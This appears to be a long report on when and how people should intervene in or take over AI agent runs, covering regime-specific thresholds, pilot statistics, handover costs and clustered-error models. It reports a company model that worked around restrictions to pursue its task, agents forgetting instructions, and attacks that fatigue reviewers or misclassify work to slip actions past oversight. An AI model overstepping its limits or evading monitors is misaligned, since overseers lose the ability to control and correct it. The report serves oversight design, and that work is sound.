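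When the agent had outdated information, the refresh turned 17 of 106 runs from failures into successes and 10 from successes into failures, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. When its information was correct, the refresh turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, a net loss of 3.8 points. Either effect could be due to chance. On 100 other tasks, the refresh produced a net gain of 4 points when information was outdated and no net change when it was correct. Together, these results suggest that the refresh's effect depends on whether the agent's information is outdated, but they don't establish it.

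If the contrast is real, these runs belong to two operating regimes, even though the chores, the agent and the refresh were the same. An operating regime is a set of conditions under which the same intervention has roughly the same effect, so one threshold suits the whole set. In the formula for a single alarm, this means similar chances of saving a bad run (ρ) and spoiling a good one (δ), similar losses and a similar demand on the supervisor's attention. In a regime-conditioned rule, the signal, threshold or response depends on the regime.

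Regimes depend on the intervention as well as on the run. On a further 67 tasks, Xiao and colleagues compared the refresh with an instruction to reconsider the plan. The refresh lowered success by 9.0 points in runs with correct information and raised it by 13.4 points in runs with outdated information. The instruction to replan lowered success by 14.9 points in the first group and raised it by 1.5 points in the second. Separating the two groups is therefore worthwhile for an organisation that can use the refresh, but has almost no benefit for one that can only ask the agent to replan.

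### Task type, difficulty and risk tier

Organisations already sort agent work by type, difficulty or risk, but task type alone doesn't identify the regime. The household chores were one type of task and contained both regimes. Different types can also share a regime. If code and a slide deck both have a version history, and a mistake in either sets the work back about an hour, the engineer can use the same threshold for editing both.

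An intervention can help with one task and not with another that is equally difficult. Suppose an agent fails nine times in ten at each of two coding tasks. In one, it lacks a password that the engineer can supply in ten seconds. In the other, the program crashes for reasons that neither the agent nor the engineer understands. Interrupting helps only with the first. The high-risk household situations that Zhang and colleagues studied differed in a similar way, as some were worth handing over and others were worth quitting.

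A risk tier indicates how much harm a failure could do, but not whether intervening would prevent it. A company might reasonably class both a large payment and a database migration as high risk. Holding the payment for ten minutes usually does no harm, but stopping the migration halfway can leave records split between two databases.

Some apparent differences between regimes disappear when the intervention rule uses a better signal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against a fixed limit such as 20 iterations and suggests intervening when the agent hasn't improved its result during the last 20 per cent of its allotted iterations. Long and short tasks could then share one rule, provided somebody sets each task's allotment in proportion to the work it requires.

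### Which variables to use

Six variables could plausibly define regimes. They differ in what they change in the formula and in how early anyone can know their values.

| Variable | What it affects | When it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline failure rate | The first estimate of a run's chance of failure | Before the run, if there are records of similar runs |
| Reversibility and stakes | The losses from failure and from a spoiled run | Mostly before the run |
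| Time available | The chance of saving a run | Partly before the run, from deadlines and duty hours |
| Visibility of errors | Which signals work, and the chance of saving a run | Partly before the run, for example whether tests exist |
| Response to correction | The chances of saving and spoiling a run | Only from trials with the same agent |
| Supervisor's workload | The cost of attention and the chance of saving a run | Only when the alarm arrives |

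Conditioning the rule on baseline failure rate adds little when each run has a calibrated risk estimate, because the estimate already accounts for that rate. Without such an estimate, the supervisor has to use the average failure rate of similar tasks, which then largely determines whether intervening is worthwhile. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a middle course that starts from past success rates on similar tasks and updates the estimate at each step.

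Reversibility and stakes are probably the best variables to start with, because the harness can usually read them from the tool and its target. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) includes another useful variable among its six dimensions of autonomy, which is how strongly present actions constrain later ones. One payment usually doesn't affect the next, but each table moved in a database migration changes the effect of stopping later. The framework is conceptual, so it can't show which dimensions best predict the effect of intervening.

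The time available depends on people as well as on the task. The engineer may answer a message about a deletion within five minutes at three in the afternoon, but at three in the morning nobody will see it, so the harness has to hold the deletion. The duty rota shows who is on duty before the run starts.

It is harder to condition a rule on errors that the agent can't see. The outdated descriptions that Xiao and colleagues inserted weren't labeled, so their program had to infer the problem from signs such as repeated actions and observations that didn't match what the agent had just done. The harness therefore has to predict during the run whether hidden errors are present, and it can be wrong.

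Nobody can predict from the task description alone how an agent will respond to correction. In ten runs where the agent had outdated information, refreshing that information turned failure into success. Eight of those ten also succeeded when the program made the agent look again but hid what it saw. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require new information, which an engineer would have been unlikely to guess without a trial.

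Unlike the other variables, workload belongs to the supervisor. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first and becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. When that number was 25, the system let through 57 per cent of the dangerous actions if it sent everything to the reviewer, and 42 per cent if it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions. Both figures are high partly because Turan deliberately chose tricky actions. The advantage of sending fewer actions follows from the reviewer's fatigue, which was assumed rather than measured in people, so an organisation can't use the simulation to find its own limit.

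Setting thresholds by quota can control workload. *LEASH* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer and can hand a task to a stronger agent. One gate checks for ambiguous instructions before the run, and another checks the agent's uncertainty at each action. Both thresholds are set on reference tasks so that a chosen share of those tasks goes to the stronger agent. An organisation could use the same method to limit requests to a human, but the quota will hold only while new tasks resemble the reference tasks.

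Using all six variables would be impractical because, with three levels each, they produce 729 combinations, most with too few runs to learn from. An organisation will usually do better with two or three variables that it can know before the run, using the monitor's signal to account for what changes once the run starts.

### Two older models from engineering

Car engineers have a standard way to state where a machine may act by itself. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the 2018 edition of SAE J3016, a driving automation standard, defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function". ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* gives the example of a motorway system limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry weather, while a slow shuttle might be limited to fixed urban routes shared with pedestrians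 and cyclists.

The domain is useful only if the vehicle can detect when it is leaving that domain. Guidance from the University of York requires an automated vehicle to detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by minimizing the risk itself. A regime-conditioned rule also needs conditions that a program can check and a default for when none of them hold.

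The conditions can include permissions as well as physical facts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. It describes a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to do so at certain hours. If the robot leaves its domain, all guarantees that depend on the domain lapse, however capable the robot is.

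An operating regime determines how to intervene while a system is running, unlike a design domain, which mainly determines whether the system may run. A car that leaves its design domain can also usually stop somewhere safe, but a half-finished migration may have no safe stopping point.

Gain scheduling, a method from control engineering, is closer to a regime-conditioned rule. The same movement of an aircraft's elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, has a much stronger effect at high speed than at low speed. An autopilot that used the same correction at every speed would respond too weakly at low speed or too violently at high speed. Engineers therefore choose settings for several combinations of speed and altitude, and the autopilot moves between them as the measured speed and altitude change.

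But airspeed is easy to measure, and engineers can use physics to predict how an aircraft will behave between two tested speeds. No instrument measures how well an agent will respond to a correction. An engineer can choose a threshold between two others, but there is no natural midpoint between sending a warning and undoing an action. An aircraft also responds to its elevator much the same way from year to year, while a new model can change an agent's response overnight.

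### Writing the rule

An organisation could write a regime-conditioned rule in six steps.

1. **Choose the variables.** Pick two or three that would change the threshold or response considerably and that the harness can check for itself. For the engineer's agents, these could be whether someone can undo an action and whether stopping halfway does damage.
2. **Divide the work.** Create a separate regime only where the best threshold or response would differ, and merge the rest. Choosing the divisions is also how the organisation handles the reference-class problem in practice.
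3. **Run matched pilots.** In each regime, count the runs that the intervention saves and spoils, using a test copy for work that can't run twice. If a person will answer the alarms, a person should answer them in the pilot.
4. **Set the threshold and response together.** Use the pilot's estimates and the losses in the formula, and name the person who will answer. If no response produces a gain, the rule for that regime should be to leave the agent alone.
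5. **Fix a default.** Decide what happens when the harness can't identify the regime or finds that two apply.
6. **Log and revise.** Record the regime, the signal, the response and the outcome of every alarm. In regimes where failure is cheap, leave a random one in twenty alarms unanswered, because otherwise nobody will know how those runs would have ended.

If a human reviewer is always right and never causes a run to fail that would have succeeded, the intervention threshold depends only on the cost of a review and the cost of an error. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) also shows this for calibrated agents that decide when to ask for help. Regimes that differ only in these two costs need different thresholds but don't need separate pilots.

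The finished rule for the engineer's software agents might look like this. The thresholds use the invented figures from earlier examples, so they illustrate the form and are not recommendations.

| Regime | How the harness recognises it | When to intervene | Response | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone can undo | The files have a version history and tests | Estimated risk of failure above 46% | The harness pauses the run and messages the engineer on duty | She advises or ends the run, and after 30 minutes without an answer the harness undoes the edits |
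| Single permanent actions | A payment, an outside email, or a deletion without a verified backup | Every time | The harness holds the action until the engineer has checked it | She approves or refuses, and no answer counts as a refusal |
| Work that can't safely stop halfway | The migration tool is running | Estimated risk of failure above 47% | The harness lets the current batch finish, pauses at the next checkpoint and calls the database engineer | He continues the migration or restores the backup |
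| Default | None of the above, or more than one | Before the agent first changes anything | The agent may only read | The engineer assigns a regime |

The migration row shows why the threshold and the response should be chosen together. In the billing example, an immediate stop was worthwhile only above a risk of about 83 per cent, because it spoiled 56 per cent of good runs. If waiting for a checkpoint lowers that share to 10 per cent and saves just as many bad runs, the threshold falls to 47 per cent. That is close to the threshold for reversible edits, but the two regimes still need different responses.

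Under the default, the agent loses some time waiting for a decision on unfamiliar work. Assigning such work to the most common regime would avoid the wait, but it would let the agent use an unfamiliar payment tool as freely as a code editor.

### What fifty pilot tasks can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend pilots of 50 to 100 tasks. They call carrying pilot estimates over to another domain "untested and likely unreliable", so each regime would need its own pilot. But 50 tasks give a very imprecise estimate of one of the two rates, the disruption rate, which is the share of otherwise successful runs that intervening spoils. Their agent succeeded alone in 10.7 per cent of the pilot runs, or about five in each pass through the 50 tasks, and only those five can be used to estimate this rate. If the monitor spoils three of them, the 95 per cent interval runs from 15 to 95 per cent.

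In the counts reconstructed earlier for three passes, 9 of 16 runs were spoiled and 16 of 134 were saved. The interval for the disruption rate is about 30 to 80 per cent. With the recovery rate held at 12 per cent, the break-even failure rate could be from 71 to 87 per cent. The agent's failure rate was above this range, at 89 per cent, which seems reassuring.

The recovery rate is uncertain too. Comparing the 16 saved runs with the 9 spoiled ones gives a net gain of 4.7 points, with an interval from about −2 to 11. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats three attempts at the same task as separate tasks. The pilot therefore suggests that a gain is more likely than a loss but doesn't rule out a loss. Vasudev and colleagues advise switching the monitor on only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin, which may need to be large because these intervals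 are wide.

The organisation would need about 96 successful runs to estimate the disruption rate to within 10 points, which means about 900 runs in total with this agent. If an agent nearly always succeeds, the organisation would have only a handful of failures from which to estimate its recovery rate. Pilots for several regimes could cost more than a better rule would save.

Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, reduces the problem by letting regimes share some of their data. Suppose the intervention spoiled 3 of 5 successful runs in one regime, 4 of 40 in another and 6 of 60 in a third. Treating the regimes separately gives disruption rates of 60, 10 and 10 per cent. Combining all the runs gives a single rate of 12 per cent. Partial pooling moves each regime's estimate towards the combined rate, and moves the estimates based on the fewest runs furthest.

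A simple version adds 20 imaginary successful runs to each regime, of which the intervention spoils 12 per cent. The three estimates become about 22, 11 and 11 per cent. The number 20 is an assumption about how similar the regimes are. With 10 imaginary runs, the first estimate would be 28 per cent, and with 40 it would be 18 per cent. Three regimes are too few to determine this number, so the organisation should check whether its decision changes across a plausible range of values.

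Pooling can also hide a real difference. If the first regime consists of migrations, and the engineers already know that stopping one can corrupt data, 60 per cent may be close to the truth. Averaging migrations with code edits would make interrupting a migration look safer than it is. The organisation should therefore pool regimes in which interruptions do similar kinds of damage, such as several kinds of reversible edit.

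### When the harness picks the wrong regime

Even perfect estimates are of limited use if the harness applies them to the wrong runs. Suppose intervening gains 4 points in one regime and loses 10 in another, and the two are equally common. Intervening everywhere loses 3 points on average. If the harness identifies each regime correctly with probability *a* and intervenes only where it expects a gain, the average change is

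$$0.5\times4a-0.5\times10(1-a)=7a-5$$

This is positive only when *a* is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). Perfect identification gains 2 points, but 75 per cent accuracy gains only a quarter of a point, which may not be enough to justify the pilots. Below 71 per cent, the organisation would do better never to intervene.

The 71 per cent figure assumes that the harness misclassifies both regimes at the same rate. If it instead identifies only 40 per cent of the runs where intervening helps, but wrongly intervenes in just 5 per cent of the others, it is right 67.5 per cent of the time and still gains 0.55 points. A classifier that misses many of the runs where intervening helps can therefore still be useful if it rarely intervenes in the others.

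The required accuracy also rises when the regime in which intervention helps is rare. In the 106 household tasks, the refresh gained 6.6 points when information was outdated and lost 3.8 when it was correct. If only one run in twenty had outdated information, the harness would have to classify runs in each regime correctly about 92 per cent of the time to beat leaving every run alone.

Xiao and colleagues trained a conditioned rule on their paired runs. It refreshes only if the agent has probably received bad information, the run has some chance of failing, and the expected benefit is more than twice the expected harm. They tested it on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions: information that was correct, one step old, two steps old or missing. The rule never refreshed when the information was correct, and it refreshed 31 of the 75 runs with information two steps old. Overall, it made 11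 runs succeed that would have failed and 2 fail that would have succeeded, which raised the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 per cent.

The improvement depends on the unusual mix of runs, three-quarters of which contained a planted fault. If one run in ten had such a fault, with the three kinds equally common, the same results would imply a gain of 0.4 points. A simpler program that only looked for faults, and refreshed about as often, gained 2.0 points instead of 3.0, but the difference could be due to chance. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that a conditioned rule can beat never intervening, but only weak evidence that predicting the effect of a refresh works better than detecting a fault.

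Predictions made during a run can be only moderately accurate. Duan and colleagues built a program that predicts, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will fix it without help. It was right 74 to 77 per cent of the time for the three models they tested. Their published scores imply that always predicting a recovery would have been right 56 to 67 per cent of the time. Identifying a regime is a different problem, but if it is about as hard, the rule in the 4-and-10 example would do only slightly better than never intervening.

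### After an update

A new version of the agent can change whether intervening is worthwhile, even when the tasks stay the same. On shared desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left 56 per cent of its errors unfixed, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 36 per cent. If an unfixed error always made the run fail and a fixed one never did, then at the engineer's threshold of 46 per cent, interrupting after every error would be worthwhile with the earlier model but not with the later one.

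Which tasks an agent needs help with can change from one model to another, as can the number of them. Duan and colleagues compared three models, the two Claude versions and Kimi K2.5, on a shared set of tasks. Of the tasks on which at least one model fixed all of its errors, all three did so on only 7.8 per cent, and just one did so on 52.9 per cent. Some of this variation may be chance, since each model attempted each task once. Still, an organisation that uses past recoveries to decide which tasks need a supervisor can't assume that the same list will suit the next model.

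If an agent decides when to ask for help, an update can also change when it asks. *Act or Escalate?* recommends measuring the accuracy at which a model begins to escalate more than half of its cases. An organisation could repeat this measurement for each new version.

A fixed set of pilot tasks for each regime would make such changes easier to detect. But the organisation would need about 90 errors from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift as large as the one between the two Claude models, and more to detect a smaller shift. Until it has enough errors, it can keep the rule for permanent actions, which depends on what an action does and not on the agent's record, but it should treat its other thresholds as provisional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable,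 but an update weakens the evidence of reliability because a different agent produced it.

### When someone can influence the classification

A harness that relies on descriptions of an agent's work can misclassify it. A user who dislikes interruptions may label a production server as a test server, and an agent may misdescribe a payment. The harness should therefore classify work by what it can check independently, such as the tool, the destination and the credentials in use.

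The agent must also be unable to rewrite the rule. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification of what an application's agents may do. In one sample, a coordinating agent may make up to 25 tool calls and start up to three sub-agents, and writing a note requires approval. The program that coordinates the agents can propose changes within these limits, but a separate deterministic program checks each proposal. Changing the limits requires authorisation from outside the coordinating program. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype 150 times with a script that approved every request, so the runs can show that the software intercepts actions but not that a person would judge them well.

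Workload is the easiest variable to manipulate. In Turan's simulation, an attacker tires the reviewer with harmless actions and hides one malicious action among them. If the system sends 88 per cent of the harmless actions for review, 50 of them are enough to give the malicious action a 40 per cent chance of approval. If it sends 26 per cent, the attacker needs about 100 before that chance rises above zero. A rule that let more actions through unreviewed whenever the supervisor was busy would make the attack even easier. When the supervisor is overloaded, irreversible actions should wait in a queue, and only reversible work should continue without her.

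For most work, anyone should be able to move a run into a stricter regime, but moving it into a looser one should need approval from someone who won't benefit from the faster run. This rule isn't enough for a database migration, where stopping immediately may do more harm than continuing. Before a migration starts, the database engineer should decide which response is the cautious one at each stage.

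## Taking control and giving it back during a task

The risk of stopping an agent can change during a single run. Stopping a database migration is safe while the agent is only reading the old records, risky once it has moved half the tables, and safe again after it has checked the last one. The database engineer can write these stages into the intervention rule beforehand because he knows their order.

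Other changes during a run are harder to schedule. Errors can cluster because an agent builds on its own earlier output. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result makes its next diagnosis worse. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which planting wrong steps in a model's record lowered its accuracy on later steps. The effect appeared across model sizes but not in the tested versions that reason before answering, so it may be weaker in agents built on such models.

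Agents can also forget instructions. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. An agent told to leave the billing table alone may therefore change it several hours later.

A supervisor who sees such trouble may want to take over for a while instead of sending a warning or ending the run. She then has to decide when to give control back to the agent.

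### What a handover costs

Changing control takes time, money and work, regardless of who does the task better. When an engineer takes over, she has to read the log and regain the understanding that people lose when they only watch. When she gives control back, she has to tell the agent what she changed.

Suppose an engineer supervises an agent, and each error it makes causes 50 minutes of rework. If she does the work herself, she makes no errors but spends 10 minutes on every ten-minute block. If handovers take no time, she should take over whenever the chance of an error in the next block is above 20 per cent, because at 20 per cent the expected rework is 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes, the same time she would spend doing the block herself.

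Now suppose that each handover takes 4 minutes and the risk alternates between 22 and 18 per cent for an hour, with the agent in control at the start. With a single threshold of 20 per cent, control changes hands in every block. The engineer spends 30 minutes working, the agent's errors are expected to lose 27 minutes, and the six handovers take 24, for an expected total of 81 minutes. If she had left the agent in control throughout, the expected total would have been 60 minutes.

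She could prevent this by using two thresholds, taking over when the risk rises above 30 per cent and giving control back only when it falls below 10 per cent. Between the two, whoever has control keeps it. At 30 per cent, being in control saves her 5 minutes per block, so two blocks are enough to make up for the 8 minutes spent taking over and later returning control. A thermostat avoids constant switching in the same way, by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

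The best gap depends on how much a handover disrupts the task and how long a change in risk usually lasts. A wider gap means fewer handovers, but it leaves the wrong party in control for longer.

### A model of clustered errors

Yan and colleagues built a mathematical model of the decision to take control or give it back. In the human-directed mode, which costs more to run, a person chooses what to do and how much effort to spend checking the AI's suggestions. In the autonomous mode, the AI acts with only a small automatic safeguard.

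The model treats incidents as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use the same idea for aftershocks. With one type of incident and the simplest kind of fading, the rate at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+(1-v)\sum_{t_k<t}\alpha\exp\!\big(-\beta(t-t_k)\big)$$

Here μ is the rate without any recent incidents, and the $t_k$ are the times of past incidents. Each incident adds α to the rate, and β sets how quickly that increase fades. The checking effort *v* runs from 0 to 1 and reduces only the part of the rate that comes from past incidents.

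Suppose μ is 0.1 incidents per hour, each incident adds 0.4, and the addition halves every hour. After an incident at noon, the rate jumps to 0.5. By one o'clock it has fallen to 0.3, and a second incident then raises it to 0.7. If the engineer takes over and checks with an effort of 0.75, the rate drops to 0.25.

With these numbers, each unchecked incident directly triggers about 0.58 more (α/β), and those can trigger others, so one incident leads to a cluster of about 2.4 incidents on average. A checking effort of 0.75 reduces the average cluster to about 1.2, so checking can prevent further incidents in addition to the errors it catches directly.

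The full model has two kinds of incident, and each can raise the rate of the other. A state incident is a false picture of the project, and an action incident is an action the agent can't take or isn't allowed to take. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong folder, although its earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later, it had already looked at the code that contained a login step but reported that the step was missing from the setup.

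In the model, the supervisor chooses how urgently to switch, but not the exact moment. At a switching rate of 2 per hour, the average wait is 30 minutes. Yan and colleagues say this approach suits sustained supervision but not emergencies, which need an immediate override.

Double thresholds follow from the costs in the model. In the version that assumes full information, the best switching rate is

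$$\nu=\frac{(\text{value of the other mode}-\text{value of the current mode})-0.20}{0.30}$$

within limits of 0 and 4. The 0.20 is the handover fee. If the other mode is better by less than that, the rate is zero and control stays where it is.

### How well incident history predicts errors

Yan and colleagues tested part of this model on two archives, AgentLogs and ODCV-Bench. AgentLogs records coding agents at work on GitHub. The researchers kept 163 sessions from five repositories, fitted their models to 85 and predicted the incidents in the other 78. ODCV-Bench contains 950 runs in which an agent's goal conflicts with its constraints. It doesn't record the time of each step, so the researchers predicted which decisions would contain a technical failure, such as a call to an unknown tool. For both archives, they compared a model that used incident history with one that used only background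 facts, such as the repository and how far the run had gone.

| Data | What the model predicts | Gain from incident history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | When an incident happens | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs | When it happens and of which kind | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether a decision contains a failure | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

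A gain of one nat means the model assigned about 2.7 times as much probability to what happened. The 78 test sessions contained 52 incidents, so a gain of 10 nats is a factor of about 1.2 per incident. The ODCV-Bench gain is a little smaller, about 1.15 per failure. History improves the predictions, but a supervisor who relied on it would still be surprised often.

The coding result rests on few cases, since only 8 of the 78 test sessions had more than one incident. On an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the gain in timing was 1.9 nats (95 per cent interval −2.1 to 6.5). Yan and colleagues enlarged the test set after exploring the data, and they call the analysis exploratory.

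Clustering also doesn't show that one error leads to the next, because a hard task can produce several unrelated errors. Either way, an incident is a good reason for the engineer to look more closely, but correcting the first error will prevent later ones only if they depend on it.

### What the simulation assumes

Yan and colleagues studied control using a simulation in which a program learned when to switch modes. No person took part; the "human" mode is a set of equations that has higher costs and can suppress incidents. The score combines the project's quality with the costs of work, checking, instability and handovers, and higher is better.

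| Policy | Score when the AI starts | Score when the human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned, with timed incident history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without timed history | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |

The policy with incident history did better than leaving either the human or the agent in control throughout. Without that history, a policy that started with the human did worse than never switching. But with two other learning methods, adding the history lowered the score slightly. Each score comes from a single trained policy, so another training run could change the ranking.

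As we would expect from double thresholds, who started a run mattered more when the handover fee was higher. When the fee went from half to twice its usual level, the human's share of the time rose from 58 to 82 per cent in runs that the human started, but fell from 45 to 43 per cent in runs that the AI started.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that checking reduces later errors. Neither archive can show this, because nobody varied the amount of checking, and the simulation can't test it, because it is built into the equations. The closest evidence that Yan and colleagues cite is that outside feedback, including feedback from people, improved models' code repairs by an amount that depended on the quality of the feedback.

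The second assumption is that the supervisor sees every incident immediately. In the coding sessions, the labels sometimes relied on evidence that appeared only later, and a supervisor may never notice a false statement about a setup file. Yan and colleagues note that when supervisors notice incidents late, more can build up before anyone takes over, which may make steady supervision more valuable than waiting for a warning. To use the model, an organisation would have to measure how much its supervisors' checking helps and how late they notice errors.

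### Short takeovers that end by themselves

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler design that needs no estimate of risk. The default controller is Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. A program counts how often Jev has taken each action in the same observed situation. When Jev proposes an action for the third time in that situation, the program blocks it and gives control to a larger language model for at most two actions. Control then returns to Jev automatically, and another loop can trigger another takeover.

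Both the default controller and the helper are programs, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. With seven helpers, average success rose from 77.6 to 98.6 per cent on household chores, from 39.0 to 99.1 per cent on a map-reading game and from 54.0 to 84.1 per cent on a cooking game. Using the helper for every action produced success rates of 98.8, 99.7 and 94.3 per cent respectively, but usually took longer and cost more.

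The timing of takeovers seems to matter as well as their number. When the helper took over at random for about as many actions, success was 74 per cent on the map game and 75 per cent on the cooking game, compared with 99 and 86 per cent when repetition triggered the takeovers. Part of this gap could come from length, since the random takeovers lasted only one action each.

Yu and colleagues also tried different limits on 60 more tasks. Takeovers of one, two and three actions led to 52, 53 and 50 solved tasks, results too close to show which length is best. But one-action takeovers required 887 handovers to the helper, while two-action takeovers required 412. Waiting for one more repetition before the takeover reduced solved tasks from 53 to 47 and increased requests to the helper.

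A human supervisor couldn't work this way, because the helper reads the whole record almost immediately, whereas the engineer in the earlier example needs 8 minutes to take over and return control. At 8 minutes each, 412 takeovers would take about 55 hours. For a person, the automatic return is more useful with a longer limit, such as half an hour, and a check that the agent is making progress. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their program returns control without this check.

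Repetition also appears too late to help prevent irreversible mistakes. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 cooking games when it chose every action, but only 83 as the helper. In all 17 lost games, Jev had already taken an irreversible action, such as destroying an ingredient. This supports keeping a separate rule for irreversible actions, whatever rule governs takeovers.

### When the human may not answer

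Handing control to a person works only if that person responds. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe learned this from Electric Elves, which they describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011; first published 2002). The system ran for over six months at a research institute in California and gave each researcher a software agent that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations.

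In the first version, an agent that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent decided for itself. As a result, one agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers. The strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide and then lets the agent act. A strategy can also include a step D, which changes the arrangements to allow more time, for example by postponing the meeting. To evaluate a strategy, the agent takes the quality of each possible decision, subtracts the loss caused by waiting for it, and weights the result by the chance that an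 answer arrives at that moment.

Suppose the migration agent has paused at a safe checkpoint because it can't tell whether a table is still in use. The database engineer's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's guess is worth 4. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.2 points because the company's website is down. The engineer has a 50 per cent chance of answering within five minutes, and if he does, he takes 2.5 minutes on average.

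If the agent decides alone, the value is 4. With H(5)A, it is 0.5 × (10 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (4 − 1), or 6.25. If he doesn't answer, the agent could instead reopen the website on the old database for half an hour, which subtracts 1 point. If he has an 80 per cent chance of answering in that time, the value rises to 8.15. Waiting would be the worst choice if he had gone home, because twelve hours of silence would subtract 144 points.

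The rule for the coding agent already has the form of such a strategy, because the harness undoes the edits if the engineer hasn't answered within 30 minutes. That fallback is safe, but the fallback in Electric Elves was sometimes to cancel a meeting, so how well a time limit works depends on the action that follows it. Planning the whole sequence also avoids the 50 small delays, because the agent can compare them with one long delay at the start.

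Scerri and colleagues report that the new method made sensible decisions over several months of use, but this is mostly their own judgement of their system. Users could also forbid particular actions or require the agent to ask. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, suggest using such strategies for today's agents and add that the calculations would have to account for uncertain results from tools, reversibility, permissions and whether a person is available. An agent that moves meetings needs little of this, but one that moves databases may already have actions under way when it asks a person what to do.

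### How agents handle a change of instructions

A supervisor often takes control only long enough to change the agent's instructions. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can act on a message that does this. They interrupted agents about 60 per cent of the way through 165 tasks on websites such as online shops and maps. The messages added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. A language model wrote them, and the researchers reviewed them.

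Six models from 2025 or earlier acted as the agent. When a message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 per cent of the tasks and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, about 23 per cent. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. Agents that never received a correction almost always failed, but when the message withdrew a condition, receiving it often made little difference to whether the agent eventually succeeded.

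A message may not be enough to correct an agent. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's search box, so its answer described the wrong journey. A supervisor who corrects an agent should therefore check that the correction appears in the website or file, not only in the agent's reply.

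The added requirement sometimes disrupted a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Across the six models, 105 runs succeeded without the message, and 20 of these failed when the agent received it, a disruption rate of about 19 per cent. The rate ranged from 1 in 22 for Opus to 5 in 14 for Mistral. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The messages turned far more failures into successes than successes into failures, but only because the agents lacked information they needed.

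For the same reason, the fact that success rose with more interruptions doesn't show that interrupting is harmless. Opus succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one message and 42 per cent with three, because each message supplied another necessary fact. The published comparisons also don't include runs with complete instructions from the start, so they can't show how much worse an agent does when it learns something late.

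### Withdrawing a model and restoring it

Organisations can also take control of every run at once. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model had sometimes worked around restrictions to pursue its task. Existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

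It then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run so far instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the agent may continue. The user knows the most about the task but also wants it finished.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company gives no figures, and the model didn't necessarily try the same thing again in each replay. By 20 July, several weeks after limited access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had also begun adjusting the first version, which was deliberately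 cautious, to interrupt less.

OpenAI's condition for giving control back differs from the one in the model by Yan and colleagues. In their model, risk falls during a quiet period because older incidents count for less, so time alone can justify a return to autonomy. But an AI model that nobody is using can't cause incidents, so a quiet month is no evidence of how it will behave when it returns. After a complete withdrawal, an organisation needs to run new tests before it restores access, and then limit use for a period.
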